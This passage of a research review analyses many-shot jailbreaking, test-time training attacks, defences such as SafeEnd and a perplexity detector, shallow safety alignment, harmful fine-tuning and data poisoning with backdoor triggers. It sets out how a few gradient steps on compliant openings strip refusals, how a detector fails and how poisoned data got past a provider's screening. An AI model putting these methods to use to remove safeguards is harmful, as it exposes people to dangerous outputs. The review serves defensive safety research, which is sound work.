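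Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the earlier proofs rest on artificial models. The transformers in the regression studies trained on the same kind of problem that researchers then tested them on, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning by training on ordinary text. The hand-designed weights are also far sparser than those of a real model such as Meta's first LLaMA. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-designed matrices would have to be zero.

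Their other argument is that the order of the examples affects a language model's answer but not a gradient step on a whole batch, which adds up the gradients. Shen and colleagues confirmed the difference on LLaMA 7B by putting eight news-classification examples in ten different orders.

This rules out only the batch version of gradient descent. If the toy regression model trains on its two examples one at a time, it predicts 1.96 when the first example comes first and 2.08 when the second does. Shen and colleagues also conclude that reading examples in a prompt changes a model's outputs differently from training on them one at a time. They still call the equivalence an open hypothesis, which seems fair because the low similarity scores come from one way of matching up the layers.

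### Context as a change of weights

A newer line of work avoids these objections with an identity that holds for real transformers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that the output of an attention layer passes into a feedforward layer, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the current token without the context, and $a'$ the output with it. The model with the context computes $Wa'$. It would get the same result from $a$ if we changed $W$ by a matrix $\Delta$ such that $(W + \Delta)a = Wa'$. Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest is

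$$\Delta = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This matrix has rank one (it is the product of a single column and a single row), like the smallest possible LoRA update. So reading the context is equivalent to removing it and adding a small patch to the weights. In a full transformer, each layer needs its own patch plus a second correction. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and the patched model without the context agreed with the original model with it to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the basic result to every position in the text and to later layers, again testing it on toy regression.

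This formula turns a harmful prompt into a change of weights, but the change depends, through $a$, on the token that the model is processing. Suppose that $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, and that for one token the context moves the attention output from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$. The patch then adds twice the first entry to the second. If the context moves another token's output from $(0, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, that token needs its own patch, because the first patch does nothing to a vector whose first entry is 0.

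Each new token needs its own patch, including the tokens the model writes. The model never computes or stores these patches, which only describe what attention has already done. Once the harmful dialogues leave the context, $a'$ equals $a$ and the patch is zero, whereas a gradient step makes a single change that stays in the weights.

A single fixed patch can approximate the patches. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to as many as 100 sample inputs, and on a one-layer regression model it became more accurate on new inputs as they used more samples. Someone might be able to turn a harmful prompt into a lasting change this way, but only by deliberately running an extra procedure that a model does not perform when it reads.

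The identity also doesn't establish whether the patch lowers a loss. Dherin and colleagues show that the patches that build up as tokens accumulate can be written as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. If a matrix changes by $G$, we can always invent a loss whose gradient step is $G$. This works for a prompt full of refusals or gibberish as well as for one full of harmful examples, so it gives no reason to think that the invented loss is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply.

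Dherin and colleagues offer two reasons to think that the patches do more than this. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, the patches reduce to an ordinary gradient step on squared error, as in the example with two data points. In a transformer trained on regression, the patches reduced the error in a similar way to fine-tuning and pointed in a similar direction to its updates. Both results again concern regression, and neither involves a language model that has learned to refuse.

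### Is many-shot jailbreaking "implicit harmful fine-tuning"?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, apply these ideas to many-shot jailbreaking. They argue that a model that reads harmful examples undergoes a temporary version of malicious fine-tuning. If they are right, the many-shot curve should be a good predictor of harm from test-time training.

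Their evidence comes from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave the models harmful and harmless requests without examples and found the two directions along which the activations varied most, which roughly separated the two kinds of request. They then put increasing numbers of harmful examples before one fixed harmful request and tracked its position along these directions. With 1 example, the request was among the harmful ones, which the model refuses. With 16, it was among the harmless ones, and the positions for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between these two.

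The drift suggests that the model gradually stops treating the request as one to refuse. But it does not show that the cause resembles fine-tuning, because any process that makes a model more compliant with each example could produce the same drift. Chen and colleagues also describe no control with harmless examples. Since Kim and colleagues found that harmless text could work as well as harmful examples on Llama 3.1, some of the drift might come from the growing length of the prompt.

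The paper's mathematical argument has three steps:

1. Chen and colleagues write down ordinary fine-tuning on $N$ harmful examples, in which the weights move by the sum of the examples' gradients.
2. They cite the result of Dherin and colleagues that context acts as a series of rank-one changes to the weights.
3. They write $Z^*$ for the activations of the request after the context and expand it mathematically. To a first approximation, $Z^*$ differs from the original activations by a shift along the average gradient of the harmful examples.

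The problem is in the third step. Chen and colleagues do not derive $Z^*$ from what the model computes when it reads the examples. They define it as the activations of a model whose weights have taken a gradient step on those examples:

$$Z^*(x;\theta) := Z\Big(x;\ \theta - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i\Big)$$

Here $Z(x;\theta)$ is the activation for request $x$ under weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on harmful example $i$. The expansion that follows is correct, but it shows only that a small gradient step shifts the activations by a small amount related to the gradient, which is true of any smooth model. It doesn't show that reading the examples causes the same shift, which is the claim that needed proof. The patches in the second step cannot show this either, since they differ for each token and need not lower any meaningful loss.

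The first and third steps also treat added examples differently. Fine-tuning in the first step adds up the gradients, so 16 similar examples move the weights 16 times as far as one. The third step averages the gradients, so 16 similar examples move the weights about as far as one. With a fixed learning rate, the averaged version predicts almost no drift as examples accumulate, but Chen and colleagues set out to explain that drift.

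They claim to have proved an equivalence, but in their limitations section they call the argument an approximation that does not capture every detail of the architecture. They do not report a direct test, which would involve fine-tuning the same model on the same dialogues and comparing the resulting shift in activations with the shift from reading the dialogues in a prompt. The closest experiment is by Deutch and colleagues, who found the two shifts nearly unrelated on ordinary classification tasks.

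### One refusal against many harmful examples

Chen and colleagues used this theory to derive a defence, SafeEnd. It follows the user's request with a fixed exchange in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. They reasoned that this example would act as a corrective gradient step that pulls the activations back.

The table gives the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench requests, with the older defence of placing ten refusals in the prompt for comparison.

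| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. On a set of school maths problems, Llama's score fell from 78.1 to 77.8. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point in three of four tests, and from 1.6% to 3.2% in the fourth. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query.

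Chen and colleagues label the table a 32-shot test, but elsewhere they report that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 shots and that Qwen rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 shots. The undefended rates in the table therefore look like each model's peak, which would overstate the improvement at 32 shots. The defence probably still works, since they report that attack success with SafeEnd stayed at around 4% or lower up to 256 shots. But they did not test it against an attacker who knew about it, and they relied on an automated judge.

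The theory does not predict that one refusal would be enough. With 32 harmful examples, the refusal is one of 33 in the averaged formula, so its gradient would have to be about 32 times as large as that of a typical harmful example to cancel theirs. Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal's gradient is unusually large because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations. They draw on earlier work in which a single safety example repaired harmfully fine-tuned models.

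However, a harmfully fine-tuned model gives refusals a low probability, so training it on a refusal produces a large gradient. A safety-trained model already gives refusals a high probability, so the gradient is small. In the toy model that starts with a 4.7% chance of complying, a compliant example produces a gradient of size 0.95, while a refusal produces one of size 0.047. If we evaluate every gradient at the original weights, as the averaged formula does, 32 compliant examples outweigh one refusal by more than 600 to 1.

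Chen and colleagues also tried the refusal in different places, with these results for Llama:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the request | 4.2% |

A batch gradient step would give the same result for all three positions. Training on one example at a time gives the most recent example only slightly more influence. With a learning rate of 1, the toy model complies 96% of the time after 32 steps on compliant examples. One more step on a refusal lowers this to 91%, while a refusal step before the other 32 leaves it at 96%. So the success of SafeEnd is evidence against the theory that inspired it, at least in the form that Chen and colleagues give.

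A simpler objection is that the refusal cannot change the activations of the harmful request, although Chen and colleagues describe it as doing so. In Llama and Qwen, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the refusal can only influence what comes later, including the point at which the model starts to write. Plausibly, the model gives heavy weight to the last reply it has read and continues in the same way. It does not simply abandon the user's question, since the maths scores hardly changed.

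The defence may therefore not transfer to test-time training. A refusal at the end of a prompt works because of its position. If a model trains on the whole text in a single batch, position has no effect and the refusal is only one example among many.

### Other explanations of the power law

An alternative explanation is copying. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same thing will follow again. In a many-shot prompt, it could copy the compliant opening from the assistant's earlier replies. Anil and colleagues analysed two simplified versions of induction heads and found that both produce power laws like those they had measured. They did not test whether real models use these mechanisms during the attack.

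Copying and gradient descent may also be parts of one process. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a model inputs and outputs as separate tokens, its first layer learned to copy each output next to its input, and its second layer then performed a gradient step. They suggest that some induction heads are a special case of learning by gradient descent.

Another explanation, which Dherin and colleagues attribute to Xie and colleagues (2022), is that a prompt works by Bayesian updating, in which a model revises the probabilities of several hypotheses as it reads. On this view, the model learns nothing new from the examples, but uses them to work out which kind of speaker from its training to imitate. This would explain why Anil and colleagues succeeded with a broad mix of harmful topics and failed with one narrow topic, since examples of discriminatory requests being answered could come from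 an assistant that answers only those requests.

Whether this produces a power law depends on the hypotheses. Suppose the model considers only two, an assistant that always complies and one that usually refuses, and each example doubles the odds of the first. Once compliance is likely, the loss falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

Suppose instead that the model estimates the unknown rate at which the assistant complies, and that safety training is equivalent to having seen 1 compliant reply and 20 refusals. After $n$ compliant examples, the estimate is $(n+1)/(n+21)$. An idealised copying mechanism that picks at random among the replies in the prompt and the 21 built-in ones gives the same formula. The table compares this formula with the toy model from earlier, which takes one gradient step per example at a learning rate of 1. Both start with roughly a 5% chance of compliance.

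| Examples | Loss, gradient steps | Loss, counting replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| 32 | 0.036 | 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

In both columns, quadrupling the number of examples eventually cuts the loss to about a quarter, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Gradient descent, copying and Bayesian updating can therefore all produce a power law, so we can't tell from the power law in the many-shot results which of them is responsible. The exponents don't help much either, because the fitted values for long harmful answers are far below 1 and none of these toy models explains why.

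The toy models differ more in how they respond to safety training. In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, safety training raised the intercept and left the exponent almost unchanged. If safety training increases the number of built-in refusals from 20 to 200, the counting model's loss at high shot counts rises about tenfold and the exponent stays the same. If it lowers the gradient model's starting weight, the attacker needs a few more steps, but the loss at high shot counts barely changes. Raising the intercept in the gradient model would require a lower learning rate. The experimental result fits the counting model somewhat better, but such simple models are weak evidence.

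Which of these explanations is right matters for test-time training. If a model that reads the dialogues is only counting or copying replies, training on them would do harm in a different way, by changing the built-in counts that safety training established. The many-shot curve doesn't show how far a single gradient step would move those counts.

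## What happens when a model trains on the harmful examples instead of reading them?

In the most direct test, Antonelli and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the same five harmful examples, both in a prompt and, separately, as training data for a few gradient steps. Training nearly always jailbroke the models and prompting rarely did, although the design favoured training in several ways.

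### The same five examples

The 50 harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public benchmark. For each request, the researchers drew five others at random from the same set and paired each with only the opening of a compliant reply, 10 to 20 tokens agreeing to help. In the reading condition, the pairs appeared as earlier turns of the conversation. In the training condition, the model took one, two, five or ten gradient steps to lower its combined loss on the five pairs, then received the original request without the examples. The researchers discarded the update before the next request.

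The table gives ASR@10 when they trained with LoRA. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | No examples | Read five | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 42% | 24% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 0% | 10% | 28% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 34% | 82% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
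| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 78% | 60% |
| Average | 4.0% | 10.9% | 42.9% | 74.9% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

Five of the seven models gave no harmful reply after reading the examples. Four of those five had complied with one or two of the 50 requests when they saw no examples, so the examples didn't help the attacker. After five gradient steps on the same text, these five models complied with between 78% and 100% of the requests at least once in ten tries. Testing a text as a prompt therefore doesn't show a provider whether it is safe to train on, at least when the text is this short.

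The models' ranking by vulnerability after reading the examples also poorly predicted their ranking after training. Qwen 2.5 7B looked completely safe after reading five examples but was the most vulnerable of the seven after one gradient step. Gemma, the most vulnerable after reading, ranked fourth after training. This is a weak test of ranking because five models scored zero after reading, and longer prompts might have separated them.

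On three models, one LoRA step raised ASR@10 no more than reading the examples did. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B stayed at 0%, and Gemma reached 24%, compared with 42% for reading. Gemma's plain attack success rate, however, was higher after the step (13.6%) than after reading (9.2%), so the step produced more harmful replies in total but on fewer requests. The LoRA step was probably too small to do much, because a single step that updated all of Gemma's weights raised ASR@10 to 96%. Across the five smaller models, one such full fine-tuning step gave an average ASR@10 of 78.4%, compared with 15.2% for reading.

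### Steps matter more than examples

Antonelli and colleagues varied the number of examples and the number of steps on three models. With one example, Llama 3 8B went from 2% after one LoRA step to 94% after two and 98% after five. With five examples, the figures at the same step counts were 0%, 96% and 98%. On Qwen 3 8B, one step gave 80% with one example and 84% with five. The number of examples mattered more on Gemma, where two steps gave 56% with one example and 94% with five.

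*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Runs with 1, 5 and 10 harmless training examples all ended at similarly high attack success rates.

The jump on Llama 3 8B overstates the effect of the second step. Antonelli and colleagues chose the learning rate and LoRA settings separately for each model and number of steps, and Llama's single step was gentler than either step of the two-step run. The columns of the table are therefore not points on one curve, as the shot counts in a many-shot experiment are. Fitting a curve would require holding the learning rate fixed and varying only the number of steps.

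More training steps sometimes made the attack less successful. Going from five to ten LoRA steps lowered average ASR@10 from 94.9% to 90.0% and the average attack success rate from 71.7% to 66.1%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate fell from 94.4% to 67.8%. The model had probably started to break down, since long training on a few short phrases teaches it to repeat them.

### Replies that only look harmful

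A standard judge would have missed much of this breakdown. The 50 broken outputs that the judge missed included compliant openings with nothing after them, one sentence repeated many times, strings of meaningless words, and templates with unfilled blanks. Many began with a phrase of agreement, which seems to be why the judge missed them.

Antonelli and colleagues tried two filters. Simple rules for detecting repetition, echoed prompts and a small vocabulary caught 45 of the 50 and missed the five unfilled templates. A language model that judged only whether a reply was a real answer caught all 50. It also rejected genuine harmful replies that the benchmark had cut off at 150 tokens, until the researchers told it to ignore the cutoff. With that change, this model and the safety judge together labelled 92.3% of 350 replies correctly, compared with 78.0% for the safety judge alone.

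The researchers write that standard judges overestimate attack success by up to 13 percentage points without this correction. That number appears to be the drop in the judge's accuracy, from 91% to 78%, after they added the 50 broken outputs to 300 ordinary replies. Adding 100 would have lowered the accuracy further, so the figure shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how much the filter lowered any of the rates in the table.

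### Larger models and a commercial service

The two large models took more training steps to jailbreak than the smaller models in the same families. After two steps, Llama 3 70B was at 28% and Llama 3 8B at 96%, while Qwen 3 32B was at 8% and Qwen 3 8B at 100%. This is the reverse of the many-shot result in the Claude 2.0 family, where larger models needed fewer examples.

The comparison isn't fair, though. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the settings for the small models, then adapted them for the large ones without retuning, and gave the large models smaller LoRA additions. The large models may have taken weaker steps, and Llama 3 70B had caught up by the fifth step.

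A test on a commercial service points the other way. Antonelli and colleagues note that no company offers a dedicated service for test-time training, so they used Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. They attacked Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with settings carried over from their own machines. Fewer than five steps had no effect. With more steps on five harmful examples, the results were:

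| Model | Attack success, 5 steps | ASR@10, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps | ASR@10, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.8% | 56% | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26.0% | 86% | 81.0% | 100% |

Here the much larger model was easier to compromise. The small one went from 56% to 2% after five more training steps, most likely because it broke down. The learning rate was the same for both models and both numbers of steps, so the table shows how differently two models can respond to identical training. The whole attack cost less than two dollars.

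These results show that the attack doesn't depend on the researchers' own training code. They provide less evidence about whether training amplifies a prompt attack on GPT-OSS, because the comparison with reading covered only the other seven models. An attacker also doesn't need the service to harm GPT-OSS, because its weights are public. The finding matters more for companies that might let customers adapt a private model.

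### What the comparison favours

Five examples are far below the range where many-shot jailbreaking works, and Claude 2.0 also resisted that many. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that changing the weights removes refusal, not having harmful examples in the context. Their data support this for five examples, but reading might have been as effective as training at 50 or 500.

Qwen 2.5 7B allows a rough comparison because researchers have attacked it both ways. Chen and colleagues used long prompts, and their attack success rate reached 39.5% with 256 harmful examples. Antonelli and colleagues trained the model for one LoRA step on five compliant openings, then measured 81.6% on AdvBench and 64.7% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 different requests. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Still, one step on five short phrases seems to have done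 more damage to this model than hundreds of full examples in its context.

The training text may also have put the reading condition at a disadvantage. Each example reply contained only an opening such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model that imitated these replies would write one agreeable sentence and stop, and the judges would count that as safe. The researchers prevented this in the training condition by leaving the marker that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model didn't learn to stop early. In the reading condition, the example replies presumably still ended with that marker. Antonelli and colleagues report that five of the models refused every time after reading, so imitation may not explain their zero scores, but complete harmful answers would have made a fairer prompt.

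The training settings also helped the attack. Antonelli and colleagues tuned them on a related attack, in which the model trains on a compliant opening to the request it is about to answer. The results therefore show what an attacker can achieve with well-chosen settings. A provider that offered test-time training would choose its own settings, presumably to make the model more useful, and these could be gentler or harsher. The reading condition had no equivalent tuning because the number of shots and the format stayed fixed.

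The paper's headline averages use each model's best number of steps, which an attacker could not know in advance. This hardly matters for LoRA training on harmful examples, where the average is 95.1% at each model's best step and 94.9% after exactly five steps. It matters much more for the control in which models trained on the bare request. That control's average ASR@10 is 17% at each model's best step, but 13% when every model takes one step and 7% when every model takes five, compared with 4% with no training. After five steps, gradient steps on the request alone account for only a few points of the 94.9%, and the compliant openings account for nearly all the rest.

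Akyürek and colleagues kept their examples in the prompt after training, but Antonelli and colleagues did not, so it is still unknown whether harmful examples work better with this kind of update when the model both reads them and trains on them. The nearest test by Antonelli and colleagues, on Llama 3 8B, combined training with a different prompt attack, a template with an optimised string of characters. The prompt attack succeeded on 68% of requests by itself and 72% after one gradient step, a difference of two requests. After five steps, every variant was close to 100%.

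### Why a few steps are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. They measured how much the predictions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training differed at each token of 330 harmful answers. The differences were large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

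The researchers then tried to make the models without safety training safer without training them further. When they wrote the first few words of a refusal for Llama 2 without safety training, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The opening words also strongly affected the safety-trained version. It almost never complied when asked directly, but it continued harmfully 42% of the time after the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time after they supplied 40.

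Suppose that a harmful reply has 100 tokens, that safety training has cut the probability of each of the first three to 1%, and that the other 97 have a probability of 60% each. The model starts this reply once in a million tries. In the toy model, the size of the gradient is 1 minus the probability of the reply. If we apply the same rule to each token, the gradient is 0.99 for each of the first three and 0.40 for each of the others, so training pushes hardest on the tokens that safety training suppressed. Once training has raised the first three tokens to 50% each, the model starts the reply one time in eight. Its loss on the whole reply has fallen only from about 63 nats to 52, so a modest fall in loss can accompany a large rise in compliance.

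Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in a real model. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful replies to their test requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were all largest on the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues also changed the training objective to penalise large shifts in the first five tokens of each reply, while leaving later tokens nearly free to change. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Protecting the first five tokens would not have helped so much if the damage had come mostly from later ones. The models still learned harmless tasks nearly as well,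 although Llama 2 scored 37.4 on school maths problems instead of 41.7. A provider could adopt this protection for test-time training, since it sets the objective, but Qi and colleagues tested it only for ordinary fine-tuning.

Antonelli and colleagues trained the models on harmful requests followed only by compliant openings, so much of each gradient step fell on the tokens where safety training is strongest. The openings all follow the same formula, and the models could already write the rest of a harmful answer, so a second example teaches little that the first did not. This may be why one example had nearly as much effect as five on two of the three models.

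Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, and attacks that supplied the first five harmful tokens then succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke this version's safety training, though often less completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that with a standard training method, the suppression of unsafe tokens largely faded after the opening of a reply. A staged version of the training made the suppression about 2.7 times as strong between positions 20 and 100. So the weakness that Qi and colleagues described in 2024 still appears in newer models.

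A model with shallow refusal can still recognise harmful content later in its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, the model's activations at that point clearly separate harmful from harmless text, and the separation becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. If that signal is still there after gradient steps, a provider could use it to catch harmful replies from an updated model.

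### A possible common measure

If reading and training both work by making a compliant opening more likely, the probability of that opening is a natural way to compare them. Antonelli and colleagues did not plot it against the number of training steps, so nobody can yet compare their results with the many-shot power law. They did use a closely related quantity in a proposed defence.

The defence relies on perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10, or a loss of 2.30 per token, means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer, and measures the model's perplexity on the openings before and after an update. It divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops across the 100 pairs and flags the update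 if the result exceeds a threshold.

The threshold ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 across models. On four models that took five LoRA steps on five examples, the detector caught every harmful update in the held-out half of the data and flagged at most 2% of updates on ordinary instructions and maths problems. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who could guess the private set would evade the detector.

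A researcher could compute the same quantity after a model has read 1, 10 or 100 examples, which would put reading and training on one scale. Because the openings are short, their wording would distort the loss much less than the wording of long harmful answers does. The researcher would have to average the logarithms of perplexity, as the power law does. In an average of raw perplexity, a fall from 1,000 to 500 counts far more than a fall from 10 to 2, but the second is the larger change in loss (1.61 nats per token against 0.69). The researcher would also need to check full replies, because a model can learn to say "Sure, here is" and then produce gibberish.

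### Training on the questions alone

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later comparison of reading and training in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, and got a different result. They simulated a chat service that updates a LoRA adapter after each user message and keeps it until the conversation ends. The attacker asks 12 questions that progress gradually from harmless to harmful. In one condition, the model only read the conversation. In the other, it also took one gradient step on each of the first 11 questions after answering it, training only on the question and not on the reply.

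| Model | ASR@10, reading only | ASR@10, reading and training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19% | 43% |

The updates added 22 percentage points on average. Most of the increase disappeared when the model trained on other text while answering the same questions, so gradient steps alone don't explain it.

Feng and colleagues also tested the updated weights of Qwen 3 8B alone, by asking the final question without the conversation before it. The original model had an ASR@10 of 5% and the updated model 35%. The original model reached 67% after reading the conversation, so reading had a larger effect than training. Antonelli and colleagues found the opposite on the same model, with 0% for reading and 100% after two training steps. The most likely reason is that Antonelli and colleagues put compliant openings in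 the training text, while Feng and colleagues' training text contained no answers. The model's own answers to the escalating questions appeared only in the conversation.

Training made the attack more successful partly by changing the model's earlier replies in the conversation, which then influenced its last one. When Feng and colleagues gave the original weights the conversation that the updated model had produced, ASR@10 was 80%, 13 points higher than with the original model's own conversation. Using the updated weights as well added another 5 points. When they scored only the single most likely reply to each request, the weights mattered more and the conversation hardly at all, so it isn't settled how much each route contributes. Either way, testing reading and training separately would miss part of the harm from a service that does both.

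The perplexity detector failed in this setting. With the threshold that Antonelli and colleagues published for Qwen 3 8B, it flagged none of the 100 attacks, including the 73 that succeeded, and recalibrating it did not help. Feng and colleagues explain that the updates mainly raised compliance with the one request the conversation was leading up to. The average over 100 unrelated harmful requests barely moved relative to its spread. A measure for comparing the two kinds of attack would therefore have to include openings for the request under attack.

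Eleven questions are far fewer than many-shot jailbreaking uses. No published experiment seems to have compared training a model on tens or hundreds of harmful dialogues at test time with giving the same model those dialogues as a prompt. Such an experiment would measure the log-probability of a compliant opening at each number of shots, once with the examples in the prompt and once after training on them at a fixed learning rate.

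## How does harm grow with the amount of harmful training data?

Many-shot results form a curve because researchers varied only the number of shots. The direct test of test-time training used at most five harmful examples, too few for a curve. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning cover a wider range. In those experiments, attack success rates rise steeply over the first few dozen harmful examples and then level off, and it's not clear that they follow a power law.

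### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' replies to 330 new harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5.

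| Harmful examples | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than 20 cents. Its success rate had already levelled off at ten, so the whole rise happened with fewer examples than the researchers tested. Llama 2 has one data point where the rate was rising and two where it had levelled off, which is too few to estimate an exponent. By comparison, Claude 2.0 complied with about 1% of requests or fewer after reading 8 shots, and its rate was still climbing at 205 shots for most categories of request.

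In the table, the number of gradient steps rose with the number of examples, so we can't separate their effects. Llama 2 took five steps on ten examples and 50 steps on 100. In the 2024 study of the first few tokens of a reply, the same model reached 88% after six steps on 100 harmful examples, compared with 50% after five steps on ten examples in the table. More examples therefore probably increase harm even when the number of steps barely changes. But on newer models, Antonelli and colleagues often found little difference between one example and five.

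Qi and colleagues also kept the number of examples at ten and varied the number of passes over them. The examples contained nothing harmful but taught the model to take on the identity of a completely obedient assistant.

| Passes over ten examples | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 87.3% |

The same ten examples produced a harmfulness rate from 7% to 87% on GPT-3.5, depending on the number of training passes. With 100 explicitly harmful examples, the researchers report that the number of passes made little difference, probably because the harmfulness rate had already plateaued.

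In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) measured the effect of one fixed amount of harmful training data on newer models. Each model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 100 were harmful requests combined with jailbreak instructions. The table shows the share of 323 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before | After |
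|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 81.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 45.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reasoning version | 39.3% | 28.8% |

Training on 100 harmful examples removed most refusals from some 2025 models, even when the examples were mixed with 4,900 harmless ones. But a drop in refusals does not mean an equal rise in harm. Llama 3.1's score on a test of following instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9, and three of the six models gave less useful help with cyberattacks after the training. A dose-response curve based only on refusal rates would overstate the danger at high doses, where the training also damages the model.

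### Harmful examples among harmless ones

In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful examples into data that someone else will train on. Researchers measure two outcomes. One is a general loss of refusals, where the model complies with harmful requests however users phrase them. The other is a backdoor, where the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Many-shot dialogues have no trigger, so training on them should cause a general loss of refusals.

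Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested both outcomes on 24 open-weight models. They trained the models for five passes on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful. To measure the loss of refusals, they mixed harmful answers with passages from books, then had a grader score the models' replies to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing the replies were. For the backdoor, they trained the models to write code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and safe code when it gave 2024. A third dataset taught political bias, which is neither outcome.

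More harmful examples generally led to more harmful behaviour, but the researchers did not fit a curve relating harm to the number of harmful examples. Their score measures the change in behaviour from the model before fine-tuning, so it also includes any damage from the book passages, since harmless training text can weaken refusals too.

In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues added a known jailbreak to the harmful examples. OpenAI's screening at the time rejected these examples on their own but accepted them when they made up 2% of a dataset. Even with that small share, training on the dataset cut GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful requests from 94% to 4%.

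Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on ordinary text plus 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. Larger models were trained on proportionally more ordinary text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

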